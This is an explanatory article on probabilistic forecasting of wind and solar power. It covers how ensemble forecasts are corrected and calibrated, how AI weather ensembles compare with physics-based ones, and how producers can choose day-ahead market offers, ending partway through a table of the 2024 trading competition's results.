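A turbine's power curve gives its output at each wind speed. A typical turbine starts generating power at about 3 metres per second (m/s). Output then rises roughly with the cube of the wind speed, reaches its maximum at about 12 m/s, and stays there until about 25 m/s, when the turbine shuts down to prevent damage.

Suppose two members forecast winds of 6 and 10 m/s at a 100 MW wind farm. The outputs are $100\times(6/12)^3=12.5$ MW and $100\times(10/12)^3=57.9$ MW, an average of 35.2 MW. At the average wind speed of 8 m/s, the curve gives only 29.6 MW, 16% too low. At higher speeds, using the average wind speed can overestimate output instead. Winds of 10 and 16 m/s give an average of 78.9 MW, but their average speed of 13 m/s gives the full 100 MW. In a storm with forecasts of 20 and 28 m/s, the turbines run at full power at the lower speed and shut down at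 the higher one, so the average output is 50 MW. The average speed of 24 m/s again gives 100 MW.

Averaging can distort wind speed because weather models store wind as an eastward and a northward component. A wind of 8 m/s from the west and one of 8 m/s from the east average to a calm. GraphCast, an earlier Google DeepMind model, produces a single forecast that is close to an average of the possible outcomes. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) found in *GenCast* that GraphCast substantially underestimated wind speeds. The GenCast model showed almost no such bias when they calculated the speed separately for each member.

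Real wind farms also depart from the power curve, partly because turbines stand in one another's wakes. *Probabilistic Wind Power Forecasting with Tree-Based Machine Learning and Weather Ensembles* (2026) compared several ways of converting wind to power at nine Belgian offshore farms. The average CRPS was 16.9% of the farm's capacity with a plain power curve, 11.9% with a model of the wakes, and between 8.0% and 8.5% with machine-learning models. The machine-learning models probably did better partly because they give a range of outputs for the same forecast wind, which a fixed curve can't do.

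Dantas and Browell (2025), in *Seamless short- to mid-term probabilistic wind power forecasting*, measured two kinds of uncertainty at 73 British wind farms. Weather uncertainty is how far the ensemble members differ after conversion to power, and conversion uncertainty is the range of outputs a farm might deliver in the weather of any one member. Conversion uncertainty stayed roughly constant with lead time and was usually the larger of the two for the first two days. Weather uncertainty grew and typically became the larger after two to three days, sooner offshore than on land. A day-ahead wind power forecast that takes its uncertainty only from the ensemble's spread therefore usually leaves out the larger part.

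### Correcting the distribution

Statistical correction, or post-processing, uses the errors of past forecasts to adjust new ones. Forecasters can correct the weather forecast before converting it to power, correct the resulting power forecast, or do both.

Ensemble model output statistics (EMOS) replaces the members with a smooth curve whose centre and width depend on the ensemble. Kocsis and Baran applied it to wind speed, using a normal distribution cut off at zero, with

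$$\mu=a+b^2\bar f,\qquad \sigma^2=c^2+d^2S^2,$$

where $\bar f$ is the ensemble mean and $S$ its spread. The numbers $a$ and $b$ correct a consistent bias in the mean, $c$ adds uncertainty that is missing every day, and $d$ scales the spread of the day. They fitted all four separately for each weather station and lead time by minimising the CRPS over the previous 60 days.

Suppose the fit gives $a=0.4$, $b^2=0.9$, $c^2=1$ and $d^2=1.5$. An ensemble with a mean of 8 m/s and a spread of 1 m/s becomes a distribution centred on 7.6 m/s with a standard deviation of 1.6 m/s. If the spread is 2 m/s, the standard deviation is 2.6 m/s. If $d$ were zero, the distribution would have the same width every day, as it would if historical errors were added to a point forecast. Fitting EMOS is therefore also a test of whether the spread carries any information.

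The method needs little data because it has only four numbers to fit. But it assumes that the distribution has a particular shape and that errors in the coming days will resemble those in the training period. If either assumption fails, the probabilities may not be calibrated. Choosing a shape is difficult for power because outcomes cluster at zero and at full output. Gneiting, Lerch and Schulz (2023), in *Probabilistic solar forecasting*, describe a version in which a neural network replaces the two formulas and can also use forecasts of other weather variables. They also propose a benchmark for such methods, which uses the same conversion that Walz and colleagues applied to temperature. Its only input is clear-sky irradiance, so it has no information about tomorrow's clouds.

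Quantile regression estimates each quantile directly and assumes no shape. It does so by penalising errors unequally. For the 0.9 quantile, every megawatt by which the outcome exceeds the forecast costs 0.9, and every megawatt by which it falls short costs 0.1. Raising the forecast slightly saves 0.9 per megawatt on days when the outcome is higher and adds 0.1 on days when it is lower. These balance when the outcome is higher on exactly 10% of days, so the forecast with the lowest total penalty is the 0.9 quantile. For any quantile $\tau$, the penalty on the difference $u$ between outcome and forecast is

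$$\rho_\tau(u)=\begin{cases}\tau u & \text{if } u\ge 0,\\ (\tau-1)\,u & \text{if } u<0.\end{cases}$$

This flexibility requires more data, especially for rare quantiles. A single site should exceed its 0.99 quantile less than once in 60 days, which is too little data to fit that quantile. Kocsis and Baran therefore pooled stations with similar wind and forecast errors. Separately fitted quantiles can also cross, so that the 0.8 quantile lies above the 0.9 quantile, for example, and forecasters have to sort or constrain them. Like EMOS, quantile regression is calibrated on its training data but is not guaranteed to stay calibrated on later days.

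Dantas and Browell used quantile regression to compare an ensemble fairly with a single forecast. They trained the regression on ECMWF's high-resolution forecast to produce probabilities based on that forecast's past performance in similar weather. For the ensemble, they gave each member its own distribution to represent the uncertainty in converting weather to power, then combined the distributions. The single forecast was better up to a day ahead, and the ensemble was better beyond that. But the ensemble data were coarser, came only every six hours and lacked wind at 100 metres. When the single forecast was restricted to the same variables and time steps, the two were about equal on the first day. Under that restriction, the ensemble was better at every lead time on days when its members disagreed most, typically by a few per cent. One would expect this advantage if the spread identifies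 the riskier days, but it is modest.

### Bayesian model averaging in Texas

Bayesian model averaging (BMA) keeps the members separate. It places a small distribution $g$ around each member $f_k$ and adds them up with weights $w_k$ that sum to 1:

$$p(y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,g(y\mid f_k).$$

Members from more accurate models should receive larger weights. Unlike the usual EMOS curve, the sum can have two peaks, one for cloud over the farm and one for sun. The method assumes that the chosen shape of $g$ suits the errors and that recent weights will still be right tomorrow. It too offers no guarantee.

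SUMMER-GO tested the method on the Texas grid run by ERCOT (the Electric Reliability Council of Texas), where the number of large solar units grew from 18 to 72 during the project. Maxar pooled 178 forecasts from several weather services and converted each with two power curves, which gave 356 members. The algorithm had been developed on an ensemble about a tenth as large, and with 356 members its calculated weights stayed close to whatever starting values Maxar chose. As a result, accurate members got little more weight than poor ones, and the distributions were too wide.

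Calibration was nevertheless good at many individual plants. Averaged over 38 established units, the stated percentiles matched the observed frequencies almost perfectly in the morning. BMA also corrected biases well. One plant produced 10% to 20% less than expected for long periods without reporting it. BMA adjusted to this using recent data, while the other forecasts stayed too high. Relying on recent days made BMA's forecasts worse on the Gulf Coast, where clouds change so much that last week's bias does not reliably predict tomorrow's.

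Jascourt and colleagues also compared the hourly probabilistic forecasts with the single-valued forecast that Maxar was already supplying to ERCOT. At the established plants, the single-valued forecast had a better average CRPS than either BMA or a simpler method using the same 356 members, even though it was scored as a certainty. Most of the experimental forecasts did better in the middle of the day and much worse in the early morning and late afternoon, and the project did not establish why. The experimental software had several faults, so this result is weak evidence against probabilistic forecasting in general, but it does show that a more elaborate distribution can easily be worse than a well-maintained point forecast.

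ERCOT's control system could not take in the full set of percentiles during the project, so only the median forecast went into service, in June 2021. It covered total solar output for the next two hours in five-minute steps, and ERCOT used it to anticipate changes from one step to the next. The forecast's mean squared error for those changes was about half that of assuming that the latest observed change would continue.

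### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is the only one of the four methods with a mathematical guarantee. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (Asch, Rossellini and colleagues, 2026) applied it to three ensembles. To make an interval that should contain the outcome 90% of the time, the method takes the 5th and 95th percentiles of the ensemble and moves both outwards by an amount $c$. After each forecast, $c$ grows by $0.9\eta$ if the outcome fell outside the interval and shrinks by $0.1\eta$ if it fell inside, where $\eta$ is a chosen step size. One outcome outside the interval therefore offsets nine inside, and the width settles where 10% of outcomes fall outside. If $c$ becomes negative, the interval is narrower than the original.

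The guarantee follows from adding up the steps. For a target miss rate $\alpha$, here 0.1, the average miss rate over $T$ forecasts is

$$\alpha+\frac{c_{\text{end}}-c_{\text{start}}}{\eta\,T}.$$

The second term shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows if the outcome is bounded, as a solar farm's output is. The proof does not assume a particular distribution or that the future will resemble the past. Even a poor forecast's intervals end up with the right coverage, though they may be too wide to be useful.

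The method guarantees coverage only as a long-run average over all days. An interval that contained the outcome on 90 settled days and missed it on ten days of broken cloud would have 90% coverage, but it would miss on all the days that mattered to the supplier. The method also gives no guarantee for extremes. Asch and colleagues' version changes only the interval's width, so it leaves any bias in place, and it treats every site, variable and lead time separately.

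### From single plants to a region

A grid operator needs the distribution of total output, and calibrated forecasts for every site don't provide it. Suppose two solar farms each have a forecast of 60 MW with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 20 MW. The 0.1 quantile of each is 34 MW, and both forecasts are perfectly calibrated. The standard deviation of the total depends on the correlation $r$ between their errors:

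$$\sigma_{\text{total}}=\sqrt{20^2+20^2+2r\cdot 20\cdot 20}.$$

If the errors always move together ($r=1$), the standard deviation of the total is 40 MW and its 0.1 quantile is 69 MW, the sum of the two site quantiles. If the errors are independent ($r=0$), the standard deviation is 28 MW and the 0.1 quantile is 84 MW. An operator who adds the site quantiles when the errors are independent will see output below 69 MW only 3.5% of the time instead of 10%. If the errors move together because the farms share the same clouds, output will fall below the 84 MW calculated by assuming independence 18% of the time.

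Maxar at first added up the percentiles of all the Texas plants, which made the forecast range for the total too wide. Jascourt and colleagues thought the error was not very large, because so much of the state's solar capacity was close together in west Texas. About 2,000 MW was within 50 km of a single point, so one group of thunderstorms could shut down most of it.

Ensemble copula coupling is one way to restore the links between sites. The forecaster takes as many values from each site's corrected distribution as there are ensemble members, then assigns them to the members in the same rank order as that site's raw forecasts. In an invented example with three members, the corrected values are 40, 60 and 80 MW at farm A and 30, 50 and 70 MW at farm B.

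| Member | Raw forecast, A and B (MW) | Rank at A and B | Corrected forecast, A and B (MW) | Total (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 and 45 | lowest, lowest | 40 and 30 | 70 |
| 2 | 60 and 65 | middle, highest | 60 and 70 | 130 |
| 3 | 70 and 55 | highest, middle | 80 and 50 | 130 |

Each farm keeps its corrected distribution, and each member again describes one consistent pattern of weather. Adding the sorted values instead would have given totals of 70, 110 and 150 MW. Doing the same for every hour turns each member into a scenario for the whole day, in which a cloudy morning is followed by the afternoon forecast in the same model run.

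A related method, the Schaake shuffle, takes the order from observations on past dates instead of from the raw ensemble. Its patterns are real, but they may not resemble tomorrow's weather. Ensemble copula coupling uses the raw ensemble's pattern for tomorrow, including any mistakes in it. Gneiting and colleagues noted in 2023 that solar forecasters had hardly explored either method. Forecasters can also combine these methods with conformal prediction, but Asch and colleagues point out that they would then lose conformal prediction's guarantee.

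The raw ensemble's pattern therefore still matters after correction. FGN, GenCast's successor, seems to predict spatial patterns well. When Alet and colleagues averaged the forecasts over areas from 120 to more than 3,800 km across, FGN's CRPS was 8.7% better than GenCast's, a larger gain than at single points. This gain was not guaranteed, because they had trained FGN only on its scores at individual points. They suggest that FGN learned the spatial patterns because all the random variation in a forecast step comes from just 32 numbers that affect the whole globe.

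### How well calibrated are AI ensembles?

How well calibrated an ensemble appears depends heavily on what its forecasts are compared with. Price and colleagues checked GenCast against a reanalysis, a gridded reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a weather model. The ratio of spread to error was usually close to 1, and the rank histograms were mostly flat. Alet and colleagues found FGN similarly well calibrated against ECMWF's own gridded estimates.

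Measurements at a single mast are a harder test of an ensemble. Kocsis and Baran compared ECMWF's AI and physics-based ensembles with wind measured at 10 metres at 9,246 stations between September and November 2025. Both ensembles had far too little spread, especially in the first days of the forecast. The AI ensemble's CRPS was about 4% worse than the physics-based ensemble's, possibly because of its coarser grid. Both raw ensembles scored worse than a forecast made from the station's 50 most recent measurements.

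After correction with either EMOS or quantile regression, both ensembles outperformed the recent measurements up to 11 days ahead, and the gap between them almost closed. The physics-based ensemble kept a small advantage for about the first four days. EMOS generally gave better CRPS at short lead times, while quantile regression gave better calibration, though both left some underdispersion. For a wind farm owner, correcting the forecast mattered much more than choosing between the two systems. The comparison covers only one autumn and the first version of the AI ensemble.

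Asch and colleagues tested GenCast, NeuralGCM (a Google model that combines physics with machine learning) and the first version of ECMWF's AI ensemble on temperature and rain from 2022 to 2024. In most cases, the raw intervals for five days ahead contained the outcome less often than stated. EMOS generally improved this, and conformal prediction brought the worldwide average coverage almost exactly to its target, taking only days to come within one percentage point. The CRPS hardly changed, so a forecast can have a good CRPS and still have unreliable intervals.

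The GenCast result is weaker evidence against the model than it appears, because some of the misses may come from differences between two datasets. Asch and colleagues used the operational version, which Google had adjusted to match ECMWF's real-time estimates of the weather, but they checked its forecasts against the reanalysis.

None of these tests covers solar radiation or wind at turbine height, which Kocsis and Baran list as subjects for further study. Recent results for sunlight are mainly for point forecasts. *SolarSeer* (2025) describes an AI model that forecasts sunlight over the United States for the next 24 hours directly from satellite images. Its typical error at 1,800 stations was 15% lower than that of the HRRR (High-Resolution Rapid Refresh), NOAA's detailed regional model. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that ECMWF's single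 AI forecast was more accurate than its physics-based one for both solar radiation and wind at 100 metres several days ahead. However, the distribution of its cloud cover forecasts was wrong, a known weakness of models trained to minimise the average squared error. When the outcome is uncertain, such models forecast values between clear and overcast, so they can have a low error but rarely predict the extremes that a solar farm experiences.

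The best-known test of an AI ensemble for energy forecasting is still GenCast's 2024 wind-power experiment. The researchers used an idealised curve to convert forecast wind to power at 5,344 wind farms around the world, then added up the output of groups of farms. GenCast predicted these totals more accurately than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Price and Willson fairly called it a "proof-of-principle experiment", because an idealised curve leaves out wakes, breakdowns and other sources of conversion uncertainty, which Dantas and Browell found to be dominant in the first two days. Since then, the operational version of GenCast has added wind at 100 metres, and FGN has improved on GenCast's forecasts for whole regions. The British and Belgian studies used measured output from real farms, but they didn't test GenCast or FGN.

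### Record-breaking weather

The days that cause the most trouble on a grid are often unlike any in the training data. Early in 2026, Zhang and colleagues found that physics-based models forecast record heat, cold and wind better than AI models did. Later work suggests that much of this difference arose because they compared single forecasts. Suppose that three members of a ten-member ensemble forecast 41°C and seven forecast 36°C, in a place where the record is 40°C. The average is 37.5°C, so a model trained to forecast the average doesn't predict a record, although the chance of one is 30%. A single run of a physics-based model simulates one possible course of the weather, so it will sometimes show the record.

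*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) confirms that ECMWF's single physics-based forecast predicts records much more often than AI models do. This is an advantage when only days with a record are evaluated, because false alarms on other days are not counted. Scores that penalise false alarms more heavily than misses generally favour the AI models. All the models' forecasts contained similar amounts of information, and their rankings differed largely because of miscalibration, which a user can correct. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* found that, after recalibration, two of the three AI models it tested, GraphCast and FuXi, were the most informative in most settings, including for extreme wind.

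Ensembles allow a more direct comparison. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, tested temperature forecasts over land for 2022. They counted a temperature as a record if it exceeded the highest value from 1979 to 2017 for the same place, month and time of day. In the table, the CRPS and the frequency of records are for forecasts three days ahead, and the share of records missed is for lead times up to five days.

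| Ensemble | Improvement in CRPS over raw physics | Records observed for each one forecast | Records hotter than every member |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF physics, raw | – | 1.48 | 39–45% |
| ECMWF physics, corrected with EMOS | 14% | 0.72 | 9–16% |
| GenCast | 17% | 0.94–0.96 | 11–21% |
| FGN | 25% | 0.97 | 9–17% |

Records occurred about 1.5 times as often as the raw physics-based ensemble predicted. EMOS overcorrected, so records occurred less often than forecast, probably because the normal distribution it assumes puts too much probability in the upper tail. For both AI ensembles, the ratio of observed to forecast record frequency was close to the ideal value of 1 without correction. More broadly, *Beyond the record* (2026) finds that probabilistic AI systems outperform leading physics-based ones for most of the variables and lead times it examined, even for values beyond local records.

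Asch and colleagues, by contrast, found that coverage was worse on extremes for all three of their ensembles, and that correction helped only a little for extreme rain. Much of this conflict arises because they looked only at days when the outcome was above the 95th percentile for the date. Even a perfectly calibrated forecast would do badly on those days. For example, if the forecast were always the long-run distribution, its 90% interval would end at the 95th percentile, and every selected outcome would fall outside it. Wessel and colleagues counted forecast and observed records across all days, which better tests whether a user can trust the stated probabilities. But their count covers only temperature in a single year, and gives little evidence about the weeks of cloud and calm that matter most for solar and wind output.

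### Why rare risks are hard to check

An operator can't easily repeat such a test on its own system. Suppose that it uses a level of net load error that should be exceeded on only 2.5% of days, as it might when deciding how much reserve to buy. Over 90 days it should see $90\times0.025=2.25$ exceedances. If the forecast is overconfident and the true rate is 5%, twice the stated risk, it should see 4.5. The probability of seeing two or fewer is then

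$$0.95^{90}+90\,(0.05)(0.95^{89})+\frac{90\cdot 89}{2}\,(0.05^2)(0.95^{88})\approx 0.17.$$

A season of records would look fine about one time in six even if the risk were double the forecast probability. A correct forecast would produce two or fewer exceedances in a season only 61% of the time, so three or four don't prove a fault either. A full year is much more informative. A correct forecast would produce about nine exceedances on average, and if the true rate were 5%, the chance of nine or fewer would be about 1%.

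These figures assume that the days are independent. Cloudy days come in spells, so a year of forecasts contains less evidence than 365 independent trials. Adding sites helps less than it appears to, because neighbouring farms share the same weather. Forecasting systems also change before the evidence builds up. The first version of ECMWF's AI ensemble ran operationally for a little over ten months. In that time, a level with a 2.5% chance of being exceeded each day should have been exceeded about eight times.

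Running a new model on past years can provide a longer record, and AI models need little computing power to do this. However, the years used to train the model can't fairly test it, and the record must still include enough of the weather that causes the shortfalls.

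## How much power should a solar or wind producer sell in advance?

A producer in the day-ahead market has to offer a single quantity for each hour, even if its forecast is a full distribution. The most profitable quantity depends on how the market charges for imbalances, and it equals the expected output only in special cases. Under some common rules, the producer can choose the best quantity without knowing how uncertain its output is.

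### The best offer is a quantile

Some markets settle imbalances at two prices. A producer that delivers more than it sold gets less than the day-ahead price for the surplus, and one that delivers less pays more than the day-ahead price to cover the shortage. Suppose a solar plant sells power for one hour at 40 dollars per megawatt-hour (MWh), receives 35 dollars for any surplus and pays 55 dollars for any shortage. Compared with selling exactly what it delivers, each MWh of surplus costs $a=5$ dollars and each MWh of shortage costs $b=15$. If the plant offers $q$ and delivers $y$, its imbalance cost is

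$$a\max(y-q,0)+b\max(q-y,0).$$

Now consider raising the offer by one MWh. If output turns out higher than the offer, the plant sells that MWh at the day-ahead price instead of the surplus price and gains $a$. If output turns out lower, the plant has to buy the MWh back at a loss of $b$. Raising the offer pays as long as $a(1-F(q))$ is greater than $bF(q)$, where $F(q)$ is the probability that output is no higher than $q$. The two sides balance at

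$$F(q^*)=\frac{a}{a+b},$$

so the best offer is the $a/(a+b)$ quantile of the output distribution. The plant should offer its 0.25 quantile, an amount it expects to exceed three times in four, because a shortage costs three times as much as a surplus.

Suppose the plant's output will be 20, 35, 50, 60 or 70 MWh, each equally likely. Output is no higher than 20 MWh in 20% of cases and no higher than 35 MWh in 40%, so the 0.25 quantile is 35 MWh. The last column of the table shows the cost of the same offers if surplus and shortage both cost 10 dollars.

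| Offer (MWh) | Average surplus (MWh) | Average shortage (MWh) | Expected cost, $a=5$, $b=15$ (dollars) | Expected cost, $a=b=10$ (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 27 | 0 | 135 | 270 |
| 35 | 15 | 3 | 120 | 180 |
| 47 (mean) | 7.8 | 7.8 | 156 | 156 |
| 50 (median) | 6 | 9 | 165 | 150 |
| 60 | 2 | 15 | 235 | 170 |

Offering 35 MWh instead of the mean cuts the expected imbalance cost by 36 dollars, or 23%. The saving is only about 2% of the 1,880 dollars that the plant's average output is worth at the day-ahead price. When the two costs are equal, the best offer is the median, however wide the distribution is, so the producer needs only a point forecast of the median.

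Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must order newspapers before knowing how many will sell. Bremnes (2004), in *Probabilistic wind power forecasts using local quantile regression*, and Pinson, Chevallier and Kariniotakis (2007), in *Trading Wind Generation From Short-Term Probabilistic Forecasts of Wind Power*, applied the rule to wind power. Quantile regression suits the rule because the imbalance cost is $a+b$ times the penalty that the regression minimises, so a producer can estimate its best offer directly, without forecasting the rest of the distribution.

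### What the day's own spread adds

A producer with only a point forecast can also offer a quantile, estimated by adding past forecast errors to the current forecast. Suppose the plant's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 MWh on settled days and 20 MWh on days of broken cloud, and the two kinds of day are equally common. If the producer pools the errors from all days, the 0.25 quantile is 6 MWh below the forecast every day. With a calibrated ensemble, it is 3 MWh below on settled days and 13 MWh below on days of broken cloud.

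| What the plant offers | Cost on settled days (dollars) | Cost on cloudy days (dollars) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forecast mean | 40 | 160 | 100 |
| The 0.25 quantile from historical errors | 35 | 137 | 86 |
| The 0.25 quantile from the day's own distribution | 32 | 127 | 79 |

Two-thirds of the saving comes from offering a quantile of the forecast instead of the mean, and only one-third comes from knowing which days are uncertain, even though the errors are four times as large on cloudy days. If a trading study compares an ensemble only with the forecast mean, the saving it reports for the ensemble will include both parts.

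The ensemble's share also depends on its calibration. In the earlier example with five equally likely outputs, suppose the ensemble has the right mean but half the right spread. Its members are then 33.5, 41, 48.5, 53.5 and 58.5 MWh, and its 0.25 quantile is 41 MWh. Offering that amount has an expected cost of 138 dollars, so the narrow spread cuts the saving from 36 dollars to 18.

### When the imbalance costs are unknown

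The rule assumes $a$ and $b$ are known, but producers learn them only after delivery. Many two-price markets penalise only imbalances that worsen the grid's own. If the whole grid has a surplus, a producer with a surplus pays a penalty and one with a shortage pays nothing extra. Suppose the grid has a surplus in half of all hours, when each surplus MWh costs the producer 10 dollars, and a shortage in the other half, when each missing MWh costs 30 dollars. The producer doesn't know which kind of hour is coming, so it uses the averages over all hours, which are again 5 and 15 dollars. Wen and Pinson (2025) report in *Value-oriented forecast reconciliation for renewables in electricity markets* that the early wind studies likewise used long-run averages to estimate the best quantile.

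Swapping the costs of surplus and shortage is a more expensive mistake than assuming they are equal. If the solar plant wrongly assumes they are equal, it offers the median and its expected cost rises from 120 to 165 dollars. If it swaps the two costs, it offers the 0.75 quantile, 60 MWh, and its expected cost rises to 235 dollars. A producer with little idea which way prices will move is therefore safer offering an amount near the median.

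Using averages also assumes that the costs don't depend on the producer's own output, which is doubtful because neighbouring solar farms tend to fall short together. If they do, the producer should offer less than the formula suggests. A producer whose errors differ from its neighbours' pays less for errors of the same size.

Trading closer to delivery reduces both costs. *Probabilistic solar power forecasting* (Visser, AlSkaif and colleagues, 2024) tested a bidding strategy for solar power. Revenue rose from about €22,000 to €27,000 per MW per year and imbalances fell by 47% when the producer updated its day-ahead trades in the intraday market, according to pv magazine's *New bidding strategy for PV asset owners operating in spot market* (2024). Both gains come from newer forecasts and a second chance to trade, so they don't measure the value of the forecast probabilities.

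### Trials under two-price rules

Early evidence favours quantile offers but relies on weak baselines. Giebel and Denhard (2017), in *Short-Term Wind Power Forecasting*, report that Bremnes's quantile method raised revenue in a Norwegian test case from about 75–79% to 79–86% of what a producer with no forecast errors would earn, depending on how far ahead the forecast was. The baseline was the raw output of a regional weather model, without statistical correction or adaptation to the site. Some of the gain therefore probably came from ordinary bias correction, which would have helped a point forecast too.

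Pinson, Chevallier and Kariniotakis tested their strategies on a year of trading by one wind farm in the Dutch market. Offers based on the forecast distribution earned more than offers based on a single value. They also let the offer depend on how sensitive the producer was to imbalance costs. Hamilton, McMillan and Catterson (2015), in *Optimisation of the bidding strategy for wind power trading*, tried to improve the choice of quantile by predicting whether the market would be short or in surplus. In a simulation with a single 2.5 MW turbine, this saved just over £1,000 in three months compared with always offering the median. If the turbine produced 30% of its maximum output, that is about 60 pence per MWh.

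Producers can also reduce their imbalance costs by making a joint offer, because one farm's surplus can cover another's shortage. For example, two farms might each have forecast errors with a standard deviation of 20 MWh. If imbalances cost 5 dollars per MWh in one direction and 15 in the other, separate offers cost the farms 254 dollars an hour in total. A joint offer costs 180 if their errors are independent. The saving disappears only if their errors always move together.

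Wen and Pinson (2025) tested joint offers for eight wind farms in northern New York in *Pooling Probabilistic Forecasts for Cooperative Wind Power Offering*. They used 51-member ECMWF forecasts for 2018, training on the first 80% of the data and testing on the rest. They fixed the day-ahead price at 25 dollars, the surplus cost at 4 and the shortage cost at 12, so the best offer was again the 0.25 quantile. The table shows the sum of the eight farms' average hourly profits.

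| How the farms offered | Total profit (dollars per hour) | Gain over separate offers |
|---|---|---|
| Separately | 11,624 | – |
| Jointly, adding up the farms' forecasts scenario by scenario | 11,723 | 0.9% |
| Jointly, after a linear correction | 12,072 | 3.9% |
| Jointly, after a neural-network correction | 12,182 | 4.8% |

Adding the forecasts together without correcting them produced little gain, and three of the eight farms earned less than they would have alone. Most of the gain appeared only after a correction that made the forecasts more accurate and better calibrated. Even the best version was still underdispersed, so there may be more to gain. The test doesn't show how much each farm would have gained from correcting its own forecast without pooling. It also used simulated wind output and fixed prices, and it included no producer that offered a point forecast.

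### Larger trades on predictable days

A trader can also use the spread to decide how much to risk. Stanger, Finney and colleagues (2019), in *Optimising the use of ensemble information in numerical weather forecasts*, studied a trader who bets on Germany's total wind output. More wind makes power cheaper, so a trader who expects more wind than the market does sells power a day or more ahead and buys it back later at a lower price. The basic strategy traded 100 MWh each day. The alternative scaled the trade according to the spread of ECMWF's ensemble:

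$$\text{trade}=100\times\frac{R}{\sqrt2\,S},$$

where $R$ is the typical error of a single member and $S$ is that day's spread. The trader took a larger position when the members agreed.

Scaling the trade earned more than any fixed-size strategy at every lead time tested, and the gain was particularly clear at three days and 15 hours. This comparison is more relevant than most, because historical errors alone would give no reason to vary the trade. But the imaginary market was easy to beat because its traders knew only the average wind output for the time of year, whereas real traders all have weather forecasts. Stanger and colleagues also assumed that prices followed wind output exactly, though the actual correlation was −0.48, and they tested the strategies on three months chosen for their large swings in wind.

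Some of the extra profit came from trading more. At a lead time of three hours, the ensemble had so little spread that the scaled strategy earned almost twice as much as a perfect forecast with fixed trades, a result that Stanger and colleagues call spurious. The formula tends to increase the average trade even when the ensemble is calibrated. If the spread alternates between 5 and 15, $R/\sqrt2$ is 11.2, so the trades alternate between 224 and 75 MWh and average 149. A fairer test would give both strategies the same average trade.

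Finney's *How ensemble forecasts enhance the energy sector* gives a similar example for Italian wind, four days ahead. Weighting the ensemble mean by the inverse of the spread increased its value considerably. The example covers one month, uses much the same method and shows the result only as a graph, so it adds little independent evidence. Finney notes that energy companies do much of this research in-house and publish little of it.

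### One imbalance price for everyone

Most European markets now settle every imbalance at a single price, as many American markets do. A producer with a surplus receives this price and one with a shortage pays it. When the grid is short, the imbalance price is usually above the day-ahead price, so a surplus earns more than it would have earned if sold in advance. If the day-ahead price is $\pi_D$ and the imbalance price is $\pi_S$, revenue is

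$$\pi_D\,q+\pi_S\,(y-q)=\pi_S\,y+(\pi_D-\pi_S)\,q.$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the offer. So if the producer is too small to influence prices, its expected revenue rises linearly with $q$ when the expected day-ahead price is the higher of the two, and falls linearly when it is the lower. The best offer is therefore either the plant's full capacity or nothing, whatever the distribution of its output, so the producer doesn't need to forecast that output.

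Browell (2017), in *Risk Constrained Trading Strategies for Stochastic Generation with a Single-Price Balancing Market*, expresses this choice as a cost-loss rule. Let the imbalance price be $\pi^+$ when the grid is short and $\pi^-$ when it has a surplus. The producer should sell nothing if the probability of a grid shortage is at least

$$\frac{\pi_D-\pi^-}{\pi^+-\pi^-},$$

and sell its full capacity otherwise. With a day-ahead price of 40 dollars and imbalance prices of 70 and 30, the threshold is 25%. At a 30% chance of a shortage, the expected imbalance price is 42 dollars, so the producer should sell nothing in advance. At 20% it is 38 dollars, and the producer should sell everything it could possibly generate.

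Few companies would accept that much risk. Imbalance prices are volatile, and a producer that has sold its full capacity may have to buy much of it back on a cloudy day when power is scarce. The output distribution matters again once the producer limits this risk. Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues (2025), in *Day-Ahead Bidding Strategies for Wind Farm Operators under a One-Price Balancing Scheme*, set a limit $\alpha$ on the expected squared imbalance. The best offer is then

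$$q=\bar y\pm\sqrt{\alpha-\sigma^2},$$

where $\bar y$ is the expected output and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. The sign is plus if the expected day-ahead price is the higher one, and the offer can't go below zero or above capacity. For the solar plant with five equally likely outputs, $\bar y$ is 47 MWh and $\sigma$ is 17.8 MWh. With $\alpha=400$, it may offer 9 MWh more or less than the mean. In a settled hour with a standard deviation of 5 MWh, it may deviate by 19 MWh. An overconfident forecast would let it take more risk than it intended.

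Browell also proposes offering a quantile, but chooses it based on how much risk the producer will take instead of the ratio of two costs used in the two-price rule. A producer that wants a 70% chance of a surplus sells its 0.3 quantile, and one that wants a 70% chance of a shortage sells its 0.7 quantile.

Large producers can also move the imbalance price against themselves. Bruninx and colleagues tested several limits on how far an offshore wind farm's offers could deviate from its point forecast, using Belgian prices from the first half of 2024. They used past bids for balancing energy to estimate how the farm's imbalance would have changed the price. All-or-nothing offers lost money in the long run, because an imbalance that large can turn a grid shortage into a surplus, or the reverse. More limited deviations still earned significantly more than offering the point forecast. These profits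 are an upper bound, because the strategies used the actual prices, which no trader knows a day ahead.

### The 2024 trading competition

The best evidence on whether better forecasters also trade better comes from a contest described in *The Hybrid Renewable Energy Forecasting and Trading Competition 2024* (Browell, van der Meer and colleagues, 2025). Teams forecast and traded the output of a 1.2 GW British wind farm and about 2.4 GW of solar capacity every day for 90 days, from February to May 2024. For each half-hour of the following day, they submitted forecasts of nine quantiles, from 0.1 to 0.9, and offered one quantity for sale. The organisers scored the forecasts with the penalty used in quantile regression, averaged over the nine quantiles, and ranked the trading by total revenue. Of the 66 teams, 24 were ranked in both forecasting and trading.

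The two rankings matched closely, with a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean identical order. Among the ten best forecasters, the correlation was 0.82.

| Team | Forecasting rank | Trading rank | Average forecast penalty (MWh) | Revenue (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVK | 1 | 1 | 22.2 | 88.9 |
| UI BUD | 2 | 4 | 23.2 | 88.1 |
| Rnt | 3 | 2 | 24.6 | 88.3 |
| GEB | 4 | 3 | 25.2 | 88.2 |
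| BridgeForCast | 5 | 6 | 25.3 | 87.7 |
| LSEG Power Team | 6 | 13 | 25.7 | 85.7 |
| Ihubex | 12 | 7 | 29.2 | 87.6 |

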